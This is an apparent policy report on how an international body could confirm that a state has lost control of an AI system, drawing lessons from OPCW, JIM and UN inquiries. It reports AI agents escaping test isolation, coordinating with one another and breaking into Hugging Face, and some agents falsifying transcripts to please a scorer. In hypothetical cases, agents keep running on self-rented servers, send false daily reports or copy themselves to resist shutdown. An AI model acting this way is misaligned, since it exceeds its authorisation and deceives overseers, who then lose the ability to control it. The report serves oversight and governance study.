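# How an International Body Could Confirm That a State Has Lost Control of an AI System: Lessons from Chemical, Nuclear and Human Rights Investigations

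## What attribution bodies do and why an AI emergency might need one

An attribution body has a mandate to find out who or what caused a disputed event, and is independent of the parties to the dispute. States have used such bodies, along with inspectorates and inquiries that do related work, to investigate chemical attacks, suspected nuclear weapons programmes and atrocities that the government concerned denied. No such body exists for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments might want one if someone alleged that a state had lost control of an AI system. They would have to respond before they knew whether the allegation was true, and the people best placed to tell them would have reasons to withhold the truth.

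The accused government might hide a real loss of control, for fear that rivals would exploit the weakness or demand that it shut down its data centres. It might also invent one. For example, a state that had used AI to attack a neighbour's power grid could claim that the system had acted on its own. This claim might help it legally, because under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond a state's control can excuse a breach, unless the state caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. A rival could make a false accusation to justify sanctions or to get inspectors into a competitor's laboratories. These AI scenarios are conjecture, but governments have long had the same motives in disputes over weapons and accidents.

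Most other states could not check an accusation themselves. Laboratories in many countries can test a sample for a nerve agent, but far fewer people can judge an advanced AI system, and they mostly work where companies build such systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, stated in its preliminary report that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and even government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. So the parties able to judge an accusation would often be the accuser, the accused, or companies under either's jurisdiction. This is probably the best argument for a common investigator, though the investigator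 would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

### Losing control of an AI system

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. This definition excludes a malfunctioning program that an engineer can switch off, and a weapon that does what its owner wants, however much harm it does.

Other definitions of loss of control differ on whether it must lead to harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term wherever people have no dependable way to steer, restrain or shut down an autonomous AI system. That would include a system that nobody could stop but that had so far done nothing unwelcome. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*,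 a report for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define it as a failure of oversight "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". They also found that governments have no common framework for analysing these risks and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Two governments could therefore agree on the facts of an incident but disagree about whether anyone had lost control.

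The system would most likely be an AI agent, meaning an AI model set up to take actions, such as running code, over many steps. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds a copy of the weights can run it. Some companies keep their weights secret, but others publish them, and the Panel points out that the developer can then neither monitor how people use the model nor withdraw it. Identifying the model behind an attack would therefore not identify its operator, and switching off one copy would not be enough if another were running somewhere else.

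An investigator would also want transcripts. A transcript records one agent's actions and, if the operator keeps it, the agent's written reasoning. This could show whether a person told the agent to do what it did. But the operator usually holds the transcript, and in these cases the operator may be the suspect.

### Event, cause and responsibility

Finding that an event happened is a different job from finding who caused it, and neither settles whether a state has broken its legal obligations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, divides this work among different groups. In Syria, its Fact-Finding Mission determined whether someone had used, or had probably used, chemical weapons. Its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) then tried to identify the perpetrators in some of the confirmed cases. Whether Syria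 had violated the Convention was for the OPCW's policy-making organs, in which the member states sit, to decide.

One attack shows how the division works. On 1 October 2016 a cylinder of chlorine broke open in a valley at Kafr Zeita, about 300 metres from a hospital. The Fact-Finding Mission reported on the incident in January 2022, and the IIT published its findings four years later (OPCW, 2026). The IIT concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe", the usual standard of proof for UN inquiries, that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder and that the gas had injured 35 people it could name. It traced the helicopter to Hama Airbase and to a formation called the Tiger Forces. The team has no authority to assign individual criminal responsibility or to make a final finding that a state has breached the Convention. It sends its reports to the OPCW's Executive Council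 and the UN Secretary-General, and its information to a separate UN mechanism that prepares case files for criminal courts.

The OPCW distinguishes factual findings from legal ones. A factual finding connects "a specific human conduct" to a person or an entity, while a legal finding concerns whether that conduct was wrongful and what liability follows. International lawyers also use "attribution" for the legal step that makes an official's act count as the act of the state, but in what follows it always means the factual finding. Chemists and investigators can defend a factual finding on its evidence, and a government can accept it while disputing the legal finding.

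This division would probably not carry over to AI intact. A chemist can establish that chlorine was present without knowing who released it. A finding of loss of control is harder to separate from its cause, because it implies that nobody responsible for the system wanted the act. Investigators could report that an AI agent had entered a power company's network and still not know whether it did so by accident or on orders. They would have to rule out an order before calling the event loss of control, and that is much of the work of attribution. The IIT looks for human conduct and succeeds by naming those involved, whereas an AI inquiry could succeed by showing that no human chose the act. That would still leave open who built the system, who ran it, and who failed to restrain it.

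People can disagree about that last part even when they accept the same facts. In July 2026, AI agents under test at the developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel identified a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel had turned corporate failings into a technical mystery and sidelined the ordinary remedy of holding companies liable. The two sides are closer than that title suggests, since the Panel's press release names neglected cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. But an attribution body would need to take the criticism seriously, because governments, like companies, can use "the AI did it" as an excuse even when it is true. A useful finding would cover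 the conduct of the people around the system as well as the system's behaviour.

### Three families of precedent

Treaty inspectorates start work before anyone makes an accusation. The best known, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was founded in 1957. It checks whether a state has declared all the nuclear material it should and is keeping that material out of weapons. The state makes declarations, and the agency verifies them through inspections, seals and cameras, a system known as safeguards. Inspectors' findings go to the Director General and then to the 35-state Board of Governors, which can report a state's non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The declarations help inspectors because they can compare anything odd they find with a declared inventory. States file no such declarations about their AI systems, so an investigator who arrived after an incident would have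 no baseline.

Attribution teams have a narrower task, which is to identify who carried out a particular attack. The UN Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) in 2015 to identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria, and received its reports. The JIM closed in 2017 after the Council failed to renew it. The OPCW's member states then set up the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in June 2019. According to the OPCW, the IIT concentrated on incidents where the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use of chemical weapons and the JIM had reached no final conclusion. In purpose, these two teams are the closest precedent for an AI investigator, but the precedent is narrow because both dealt with only one country and investigated events that others had already confirmed.

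A UN commission of inquiry is a temporary panel, usually created by a UN organ, that establishes facts about alleged violations of human rights or the laws of war. The Human Rights Council creates most of them, but the Security Council and the Secretary-General have also created some. Each reports to whoever created it. Commissions commonly go further than the IIT in drawing legal conclusions. The commission that the Human Rights Council created for Syria in 2011, for example, has said which acts it considers war crimes or crimes against humanity. Commissions are attractive for AI cases because they need no specialised treaty. No treaty currently gives international inspectors the right to enter an AI laboratory, so an inquiry into an incident in the near future might well have to take this form. However, commissions generally lack a standing technical staff, which would be a serious weakness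 in a case that depended on model weights and server logs.

### What exists for AI at the end of 2026

The UN body whose work is closest to this subject is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) tasks the Panel with "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel produces one summary report a year and thematic briefs when it sees fit, and may consult outside experts informally. The Assembly gave it no power to visit sites, demand documents, take testimony or preserve evidence, and no procedure for states to refer incidents to it. Its reports are to be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The Panel's *FAQ* adds that it does not set rules or enforce standards.

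The General Assembly also confined the Panel to the non-military domain, and the Panel's preliminary report accordingly leaves out military uses of AI and autonomous weapons. Even a generous reading of the mandate would not cover a loss of control by an armed force or an intelligence service. For a dispute between states, this may be the most important limit, because these are operators whose loss of control other states would fear and whose denials they would be least inclined to believe.

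The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to its press release. In the preliminary report, the Panel calls itself the only standing UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI. It also comes close to describing the missing function when it warns that AI agents can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop" and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to account for attribution and operational control. It does not propose an institution to perform that function.

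In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went beyond surveying research and assessed a single incident, the intrusion at Hugging Face. Its assessment, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and on wider research. It is encouraging that a body of 40 scientists from every region could publish an assessment within about two months. But the Panel relied on material that the companies had chosen to disclose and on an investigator outside the UN. If the companies had kept silent, as a government hiding a loss of control would, the Panel would have had very little to assess and no means of getting more.

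Even this modest role has drawn objections. A week after the preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had not made clear how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The Panel does have safeguards. Its members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review its findings. A body that accused a government of lying would face the same complaint from people with much more at stake.

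Other arrangements do part of this work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents, which the Panel compares to established practice in other high-risk industries. A database can reveal patterns across many incidents, but it cannot establish what happened in a disputed one. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual forum for governments and others, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Johnson reports in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* that legal responsibility for harm dominated the second day. The forum has no enforcement role, and a debate about liability presupposes that someone has already established the facts.

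The Security Council has also begun to take an interest. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, and from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the session as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council could create an investigator by resolution, as it did with the JIM. But the United States and China, which together have nine-tenths of the computing power in the Panel's count, could each veto the resolution.

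## What an investigation would have to establish

Suppose the Security Council, or some other organ, did ask an investigator to find out whether a country's AI was out of control. The question bundles together several claims, some about a machine and some about the people who run it, and a few of them could be true while the rest were false. An investigator would do better to report on each separately:

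- which system acted, and who was running it;
- whether its actions went beyond what those people had authorised;
- whether any person directed it to act as it did;
- whether those responsible tried to stop it and failed, or had no means of trying;
- whether the condition continues;
- how far it extends: one firm, a network, or the systems a state itself depends on.

No institution has adopted such a list. Most of the items here follow from the definition of loss of control. The identity of the system and the extent of the problem are added because other governments would need to know both before they could respond.

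Cyberattack investigators already separate some of these claims. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and points out that answering one of these questions does not settle the others. It also cites a warning in the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, that an operation's origin in government infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing it to that government.

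An intrusion can be detected well before its source is identified, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that autonomous agents had run the attack from start to finish. It did not know which model powered them or who was behind them, and it assumed a hostile attacker. Hugging Face got its answer because the operator, OpenAI, announced five days later that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that the owner of a system probed by an agent can see the requests but not the deployment that sent them.

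Even when investigators know who operated a system, they may not know what the operator authorised. NotPetya, self-spreading malware released in 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. The United States indicted six Russian military intelligence officers, and Malik and colleagues treat whose system it was as resolved. But it is still not publicly known who, if anyone, authorised it to spread beyond Ukraine. An AI inquiry could easily end up in the same position, having identified the laboratory but not the limits of its orders.

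An AI system can act without authorisation while people still control it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that people might still control a system with unintended goals if their safety measures are good enough. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, likewise uses the term "loss of control" only when humans cannot reliably adjust a system's behaviour through oversight, correction or shutdown. Investigators would therefore need evidence of when the people overseeing the system noticed a problem, what they ordered and whether it worked. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an evaluation in progress, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run,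 as OpenAI later reported. That decision may have been a bad one, but staff had not yet tried and failed to stop the agents.

### One incident under several definitions

The rest of that episode is a good test of competing definitions of loss of control, because the dates are public and nobody claims the intrusion was intended. By OpenAI's account, the company took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet by another route, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and began containment.

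Such a case would probably count as a loss of control under the definition in the RAND report by Somani and colleagues, since oversight failed and nobody intended the consequences. But the definition also requires the consequences to be "potentially catastrophic", and a government that wanted to contest the finding could argue about that phrase for a long time.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that a system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The OpenAI incident would not meet this definition, because OpenAI began containing its agents within about a day of noticing them. Gruetzemacher chose the definition to keep emergency planning focused on catastrophes, and suggests in a footnote that such extreme events may often be easier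 to detect and verify than smaller ones. That seems plausible, but other states would want a finding well before an event became too large to miss.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give a third answer in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so one always has to ask who is in control, and at what level. By this definition, OpenAI and Hugging Face each lost control in part. OpenAI failed to achieve its goal of running isolated tests but kept control of the company. Hugging Face lost some control over its own servers, though it had never controlled the agents. The definition includes losses of control by victims, which an inquiry into a cross-border incident should probably also consider. But it is far too broad a threshold for calling in international investigators because, as Chin and colleagues observe, the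 potential for losses of control in this sense has existed for a long time.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Whether OpenAI lost control in this sense depends on what "ability" means. The more sensible reading seems to be that people cannot reliably stop a system if they do not know it is misbehaving. On that reading, OpenAI had temporarily lost control, even though it could presumably have ended the test runs on any day after 8 July if it had known what the agents were doing. Its repairs of early July had in any case held for only a few days.

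In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) surveyed this literature for the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research and found no agreed definition. One of the main disagreements was over whether control can be regained. They worry that without a workable definition, people will raise false alarms over minor events and miss early warnings of serious ones. They propose a scale based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction, so nobody would be left to investigate it. The July incident would probably count as a deviation.

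If an investigator picked one of these definitions and issued a one-word verdict, any government that disliked the verdict could dispute the definition. Dated findings on the separate claims would be harder to dismiss. For July 2026, the body might find that agents acted outside their authorisation from 8 July, that the operator did not realise this until 19 July, that the intrusion had ended by 13 July, and that containment began on 20 July. Each government could then apply its own definition to the same facts. The body would still need a definition to decide when to open an inquiry. A broad one would be safer, because if the definition required recovery to be nearly impossible, investigators would have to wait until their findings were of little use.

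### Showing that nobody was in command

The methods the IIT used to identify perpetrators in Syria can mislead an inquiry that may have to show that there was no perpetrator.

When the IIT published its first report in 2020, its coordinator, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, said that attacks of such a strategic nature would only have taken place on orders from the higher military authorities. The team had found no "other plausible explanation", The Times of Israel reported. He inferred the orders from how organised the attacks were, which is fair for fighter jets and chemical bombs, but AI agents can organise themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some assigned work to others,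 and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An outsider who saw only this division of labour might reasonably have concluded that a military unit was behind it.

People can direct an operation while rarely intervening in it, so thin traces of human involvement do not prove that nobody was in charge. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such an operation. According to The Decoder, the attackers automated 80 to 90% of it and had to step in only at a few critical decision points. In such a case, investigators could read thousands of machine actions and miss the few human approvals that mattered.

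Investigators cannot rely on research on AI models to decide what to presume either. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of traits that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the evidence overall as "weakly plausible". They mean that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses, chiefly that results from artificial tests may not carry over to real use. The rating is not an estimate of probability. The models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the events of July 2026 have since shown that agents can mount a real intrusion that nobody ordered. An inquiry could no longer dismiss the claim that "the AI did it" as far-fetched, but it would have no grounds for assuming it was true by default.

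Investigators cannot search everywhere for an order, but they can still find evidence that nobody gave one. They can list the explanations in which somebody did, work out what traces each would have left, and look for those traces. The more likely a search was to find an existing order, the stronger the evidence when it finds none. Finding no order is strong evidence if a laboratory logs every instruction to its agents and investigators copy the whole log before officials can edit it, but it is almost worthless if officials choose which entries to hand over. Investigators may want to put numbers on these comparisons, but the reasoning does not require it.

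The IIT planned its work on the Kafr Zeita attack in much this way. It considered whether someone had planted a cylinder from an earlier attack and released a chemical brought from elsewhere, whether someone had faked the whole event with an empty cylinder and people acting out symptoms, whether an aircraft had delivered the chemical, and whether the chemical had arrived by some other means. The OPCW records that, for each scenario, the team allowed that a chain of command might have organised the operation or that "rogue" units or individuals had acted on their own. An AI inquiry could use almost the same plan, adding the possibility that the system had acted without direction from a chain of command or from rogue units or individuals.

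Sometimes there will also be positive evidence that a system acted on its own. METR examined agents' written reasoning and found that they joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. This is much stronger evidence than an absence of orders. However, METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A body that relied on transcripts would need to check them against records that the agents could not access.

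"Nobody directed it" is also too vague for a finding, since direction comes in degrees. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which deals with civilians who use AI in wartime cyberattacks, proposes looking at how specifically a person configured the operation. An official who gives agents a target and a date has directed them, while one who tells them to get better at breaking into foreign networks has given less direction, but still some. Malik and colleagues add that there may be a long gap between authorisation and attack, which allows a commander to deny knowing what the system went on to do. The finding should therefore be narrower, for example that no person chose these targets or approved these actions, and it should quote the most specific instruction investigators found.

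A deliberate release may defeat the method altogether. Barrett and colleagues note that people can help to bring about a loss of control on purpose. An official who wanted to cause damage without being blamed could remove the safeguards, release the agents and give no further orders, and the evidence from then on would look like that of an accident. The missing safeguards would not prove guilt, because they can be removed for innocent reasons, as when OpenAI switched some off to measure what its models could do. Investigators could ask who removed the safeguards, when, and what reason that person recorded at the time. If the official was careful, investigators might never be able to rule out a deliberate release, and they should admit this.

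### An invented case and its rival explanations

In a hypothetical case, a state laboratory uses AI agents to test the defences of a copy of a payment network. Payment and telephone networks then fail in three other countries, and engineers there trace the traffic to the laboratory. The laboratory's government announces that it has lost control of the agents. One neighbour calls this a cover story for an attack, and another suspects that someone has framed the laboratory.

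| Explanation | What it would probably leave behind | Evidence that would best separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Transcripts in which agents pick the targets themselves while pursuing another task; stop commands that failed; damage that may include the home country | Independent records that date the stop attempts to before anyone abroad complained |
| Covert state operation | Target lists or instructions from before the event; targets that suit the government; pauses where a person gave approval | An order that names the targets, or special protection for home networks just before the attack |
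| Hijacking by a third party | Outside logins, stolen passwords, altered instructions, or a stolen copy of the weights running elsewhere | Commands that reached the agents from outside and that laboratory staff could not have sent |
| Ordinary software fault | The same error many times over, with no change of method when something blocks it | The failure recurs when investigators run the same software on the same inputs |
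| Staging | Signs of the laboratory in the victims' logs without matching traffic from the laboratory; files with inconsistent times | Records from network operators in uninvolved countries that contradict the planted traces |

An ordinary fault should be the easiest to exclude. A defective program can bring down a network by sending the same request millions of times, but it does not move to new servers when somebody blocks it.

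If a thief hijacked the agents, the laboratory would have lost control of them in the plain sense that they were acting against its intentions and it could not stop them. But this would not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that the agents be outside anyone's control, because the thief would be directing them. Other governments would need to respond quite differently to a thief than to a system that nobody was directing. An investigation would therefore have to establish, as a separate finding, that no one inside or outside the laboratory was directing the agents.

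AI may also make staging easier. Analysts often identify hackers by their habitual tactics and tools. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) asks whether this method still works when someone can set up an AI agent to imitate any known hacking group, using the same underlying tools each time. A resemblance to the laboratory's earlier work would therefore prove little. Traffic records held by companies in uninvolved countries would be stronger evidence, since a forger would have to alter those too.

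Loss of control and a covert operation are the hardest pair to tell apart. Both begin in the same building with the same model, and the suspect government holds most of the records. It could even fabricate failed stop commands to disguise a covert operation. The timing of the stop attempts could help, because engineers who cut off their own agents before anyone accuses them give up something for no obvious benefit, while doing so a day after an accusation sacrifices little and makes them look good.

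Now suppose investigators find that the written instructions confined the agents to the copied network. They also find that engineers cancelled the agents' passwords at two in the morning, six hours before the first foreign complaint, and a cloud company in an uninvolved country confirms the time. The agents carried on from servers they had rented themselves. A hospital network in the laboratory's own country also went down. The laboratory's access log has an eleven-hour gap on the Sunday.

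The move to rented servers practically rules out an ordinary fault, and the cloud company's record makes it unlikely that someone framed the laboratory or that officials invented the stop attempt afterwards. A covert operation also looks less likely, although a government might have been ruthless enough to accept the loss of a hospital network, or might not have foreseen it. The gap in the log is more troubling, because a hijacker would have needed such a gap and an official deleting an order would also have created one. On this evidence the body could report that the agents exceeded their written instructions and that the laboratory tried and failed to stop them, but it could not rule out that someone had set them off.

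A real case could also combine a deliberate order with a loss of control. A government might order an operation against one country and then find that its AI agents had moved on to two more. Investigators should reach a separate finding for each network, because a single verdict would either excuse the order or hide the loss of control.

### When officials rely on the system's own reports

In another version of the case, nobody has tried to stop the agents. Officials have the authority and the means to shut them down. Every morning, the officials read a report, written by the agents, that the tests are going normally.

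Uuk and colleagues, following an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report, call the broader pattern passive loss of control. People hand over decisions because of competition or trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Uuk and colleagues leave this pathway out of their own assessment, so their rating of the evidence does not apply to it. Barrett and colleagues describe control more precisely, in engineering terms, as a loop in which a controller acts on a process and learns of the results through sensors. Chin and colleagues similarly divide it into sensing, decision-making and intervention. The officials in this case can still decide and intervene, but they have lost sensing. Because their information is false, they will not press the off switch even though it works.

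An AI system could mislead a government without setting out to do so. The agents that falsified transcripts in July 2026 were trying to satisfy an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers. Officials who later relied on those transcripts would still have been misled.

Investigators could begin by comparing the morning reports with records the agents could not alter, such as an outside network operator's traffic records. They could then ask the officials to pause part of the system and confirm the result through a separate channel. If the reports were accurate and the pause worked, the officials were in control and would have to explain why they had allowed the disruption. If the reports were false but the pause worked, the officials had lost control without knowing it and could now regain it. If the pause failed, the problem would be far more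 urgent. A system that resists shutdown might respond by copying itself elsewhere, so investigators would probably want containment ready before they tried the pause.

Officials might be able to stop the agents only by halting the country's payments for a week. Gruetzemacher counts it as an accidental loss of control when a society has become so dependent on AI systems that it cannot collectively decide to switch them off. Whether officials in this position "cannot" stop the agents is partly a political judgement, and an inquiry's findings would be easier to defend if it reported the consequences of a shutdown and left that judgement to others.

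Investigators could be allowed to reach a further verdict, that the officials could not show they were in control. This would describe the case accurately and put pressure on governments to keep independent records. But any government that uses AI to monitor other AI might fail such a test even when nothing had gone wrong, and a rival could use the failure to demand entry to its laboratories. The verdict would be fairer if investigators could reach it only after showing that a report was false, that officials had relied on it, and that the error had allowed the harm to begin or continue.

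## Creating the body: mandate, trigger and membership

Investigators can answer only the questions that the founders of their body allow, and most ways of creating such a body let someone block it. As a rough rule, bodies that are easier to create can require less of an unwilling government.

The UN's general rules on fact-finding are set out in a declaration that the General Assembly adopted in 1991, resolution 46/59. It requires a UN mission to get a state's consent before entering its territory, subject to the UN Charter. In practice, that exception applies when the Security Council has obliged the state to cooperate. The mission's report "should be limited to a presentation of findings of a factual nature", and the OPCW cites this line to explain why the IIT leaves legal findings to others. The declaration is not binding, and human rights commissions often go beyond factual findings.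 An AI investigator would still do well to observe the limit, because a government might accept a panel of engineers' account of what its AI systems did even if it would never let them judge its conduct.

### Who can create an inquiry, and who can block it

| Route | What it takes | Who can block it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Any of the five permanent members | JIM, 2015 |
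| UN General Assembly | A majority, or two-thirds on important questions | A large bloc, but no single state | Evidence mechanism for Syria, 2016 |
| Human Rights Council | A majority of the members voting, out of 47 | A bloc of members | Commission on Syria, 2011 |
| Conference of a treaty's parties | Whatever the treaty requires; two-thirds of votes cast at the OPCW | Just over a third of the voters | IIT, 2018 |
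| UN Secretary-General | A personal decision, often at a state's request | The Secretary-General, by declining | Bhutto inquiry, 2009 |
| Coalition of affected states | Agreement among its members | No outsider, though outsiders can withhold evidence | MH17 team, 2014 |
| Consent of the state concerned | An invitation | That state | OPCW visit to Salisbury, 2018 |

Only the Security Council can oblige an unwilling state to cooperate. When the Council was deadlocked over Syria in December 2016, the General Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), which prepares case files on Syria for criminal courts. Permanent members of the Council have no veto in the Assembly, but the Assembly could not make Syria admit the IIIM's staff.

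The Human Rights Council can move quickly because a third of its members can call a special session. But its inquiries must concern human rights. That would clearly include a case where AI agents shut down a hospital network, but it might not include one where they entered a foreign bank's servers and did no visible damage.

The Secretary-General can act alone and has standing authority to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks when a member state asks. But a Secretary-General who wants a second term needs the support of all five permanent members, and so has reason to be cautious about accusing one of them.

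An invitation from the suspect government does not guarantee its officials' cooperation. In 2009, at Pakistan's request, the UN Secretary-General appointed three commissioners to investigate the assassination of Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister. They reported that senior officials had tried to obstruct their access to military and intelligence sources. An invitation from a victim state may be more useful. *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the OPCW decision that created the IIT, also lets any member state that is investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory ask for experts to help identify the perpetrators. Under a similar rule for AI, a state whose payment network had failed could open its logs to international investigators without anyone else's permission.

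### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

The Security Council created the JIM for a one-year term on 7 August 2015, with Russia and the United States both in favour. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235 (2015)*, the JIM was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" those involved in chemical attacks in Syria, but only where the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had already found that chemical weapons were used or likely used. The Secretary-General had 20 days to recommend terms of reference, the Council intended to respond within five, and the JIM had to complete its first report within 90 days of starting full operations. The Council also stressed that Syria had to give investigators access to any place, person or material they had reasonable grounds to request.

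The JIM issued seven reports and attributed six attacks, which Hart lists in *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It held the Syrian government responsible for releasing chlorine at Talmenes in 2014 and at Qmenas and Sarmin in 2015, and for the sarin attack that killed at least 86 people at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It attributed two sulphur mustard attacks, at Marea and Umm Hawsh, to the Islamic State group. The JIM examined eight scenarios for Khan Shaykhun, including one in which someone had staged the attack to incriminate the government, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017).

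The JIM's short mandate did damage even before the vetoes. When the Council was late in extending it in 2016, the JIM could not operate for months and many of its experienced staff left. Several ambassadors recalled this on 24 October 2017, when the United States asked the Council to renew the mandate for another year. Russia proposed waiting until 7 November so that the Council could first read the JIM's report on Khan Shaykhun, which was due in two days. The United States replied that the Council had to renew the mandate as soon as possible to avoid interrupting the work, and Britain said that linking the mandate to the report would politicise it. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records that the Council refused to wait and then voted 11 to 2 for renewal, with China and Kazakhstan abstaining, but Russia cast one of the two votes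 against and so vetoed it.

The report came out on 26 October and blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally. On 16 November Russia vetoed another one-year renewal. A rival Bolivian draft, also for a one-year extension, got only four votes, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. The next day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal for 30 more days, and the JIM had to stop work, Sanders-Zakre reported in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. Sweden had told the Council in October that some 60 alleged cases were outstanding.

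Some of Russia's complaints had merit. The JIM had not gone to Khan Shaykhun, and Egypt, which voted for renewal in October, also wanted investigators to visit the sites. But the order Russia preferred let it decide the JIM's future after learning whom the JIM blamed. The Americans wanted the vote first, probably so that Russia would have to decide before it knew the findings.

A body for AI should not have to seek renewal from states it may have just accused. Its mandate could last until the work is finished, or it could continue unless the Council votes to end it, which would let any permanent member keep the investigation going by vetoing that vote. The Council's July 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, adopted weeks before it created the JIM, used a similar rule. A complaint by one party to the nuclear deal would bring back UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted,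 and any permanent member could veto that vote. It would be difficult to persuade the permanent members to accept such a rule for AI, but easier if no state had yet been accused.

### How the OPCW conference created the IIT

After the JIM ended, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could still establish that a chemical attack had happened, but nobody had a mandate to name the attacker. On 30 May 2018, 11 states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, requested a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote. Britain led the effort and had its own grievance because someone had used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, that March.

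After defeating five amendments, each by more than three to one, the conference adopted the British text, decision C-SS-4/DEC.3, on 27 June by 82 votes to 24. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists Russia, China, India, Iran, South Africa and Syria among the opponents. Another 26 states abstained, according to McLeish's chapter *Chemical weapons* in the same institute's yearbook. The Convention requires two-thirds of the members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions, so the text passed with 77% of the votes cast. If abstentions had counted, its share would have been 62% and it would have failed.

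Russia objected that the decision exceeded the OPCW's authority. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, Kalamanov (2018) told the conference that no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to attribute violations, that only a formal amendment of the Convention could create such a mandate, and that attribution was part of the Security Council's exclusive power to coerce states. He also argued that the decision would impose obligations that members had never accepted. Iran made a similar case, and Syria added that the sponsors had used threats and intimidation to get the text through.

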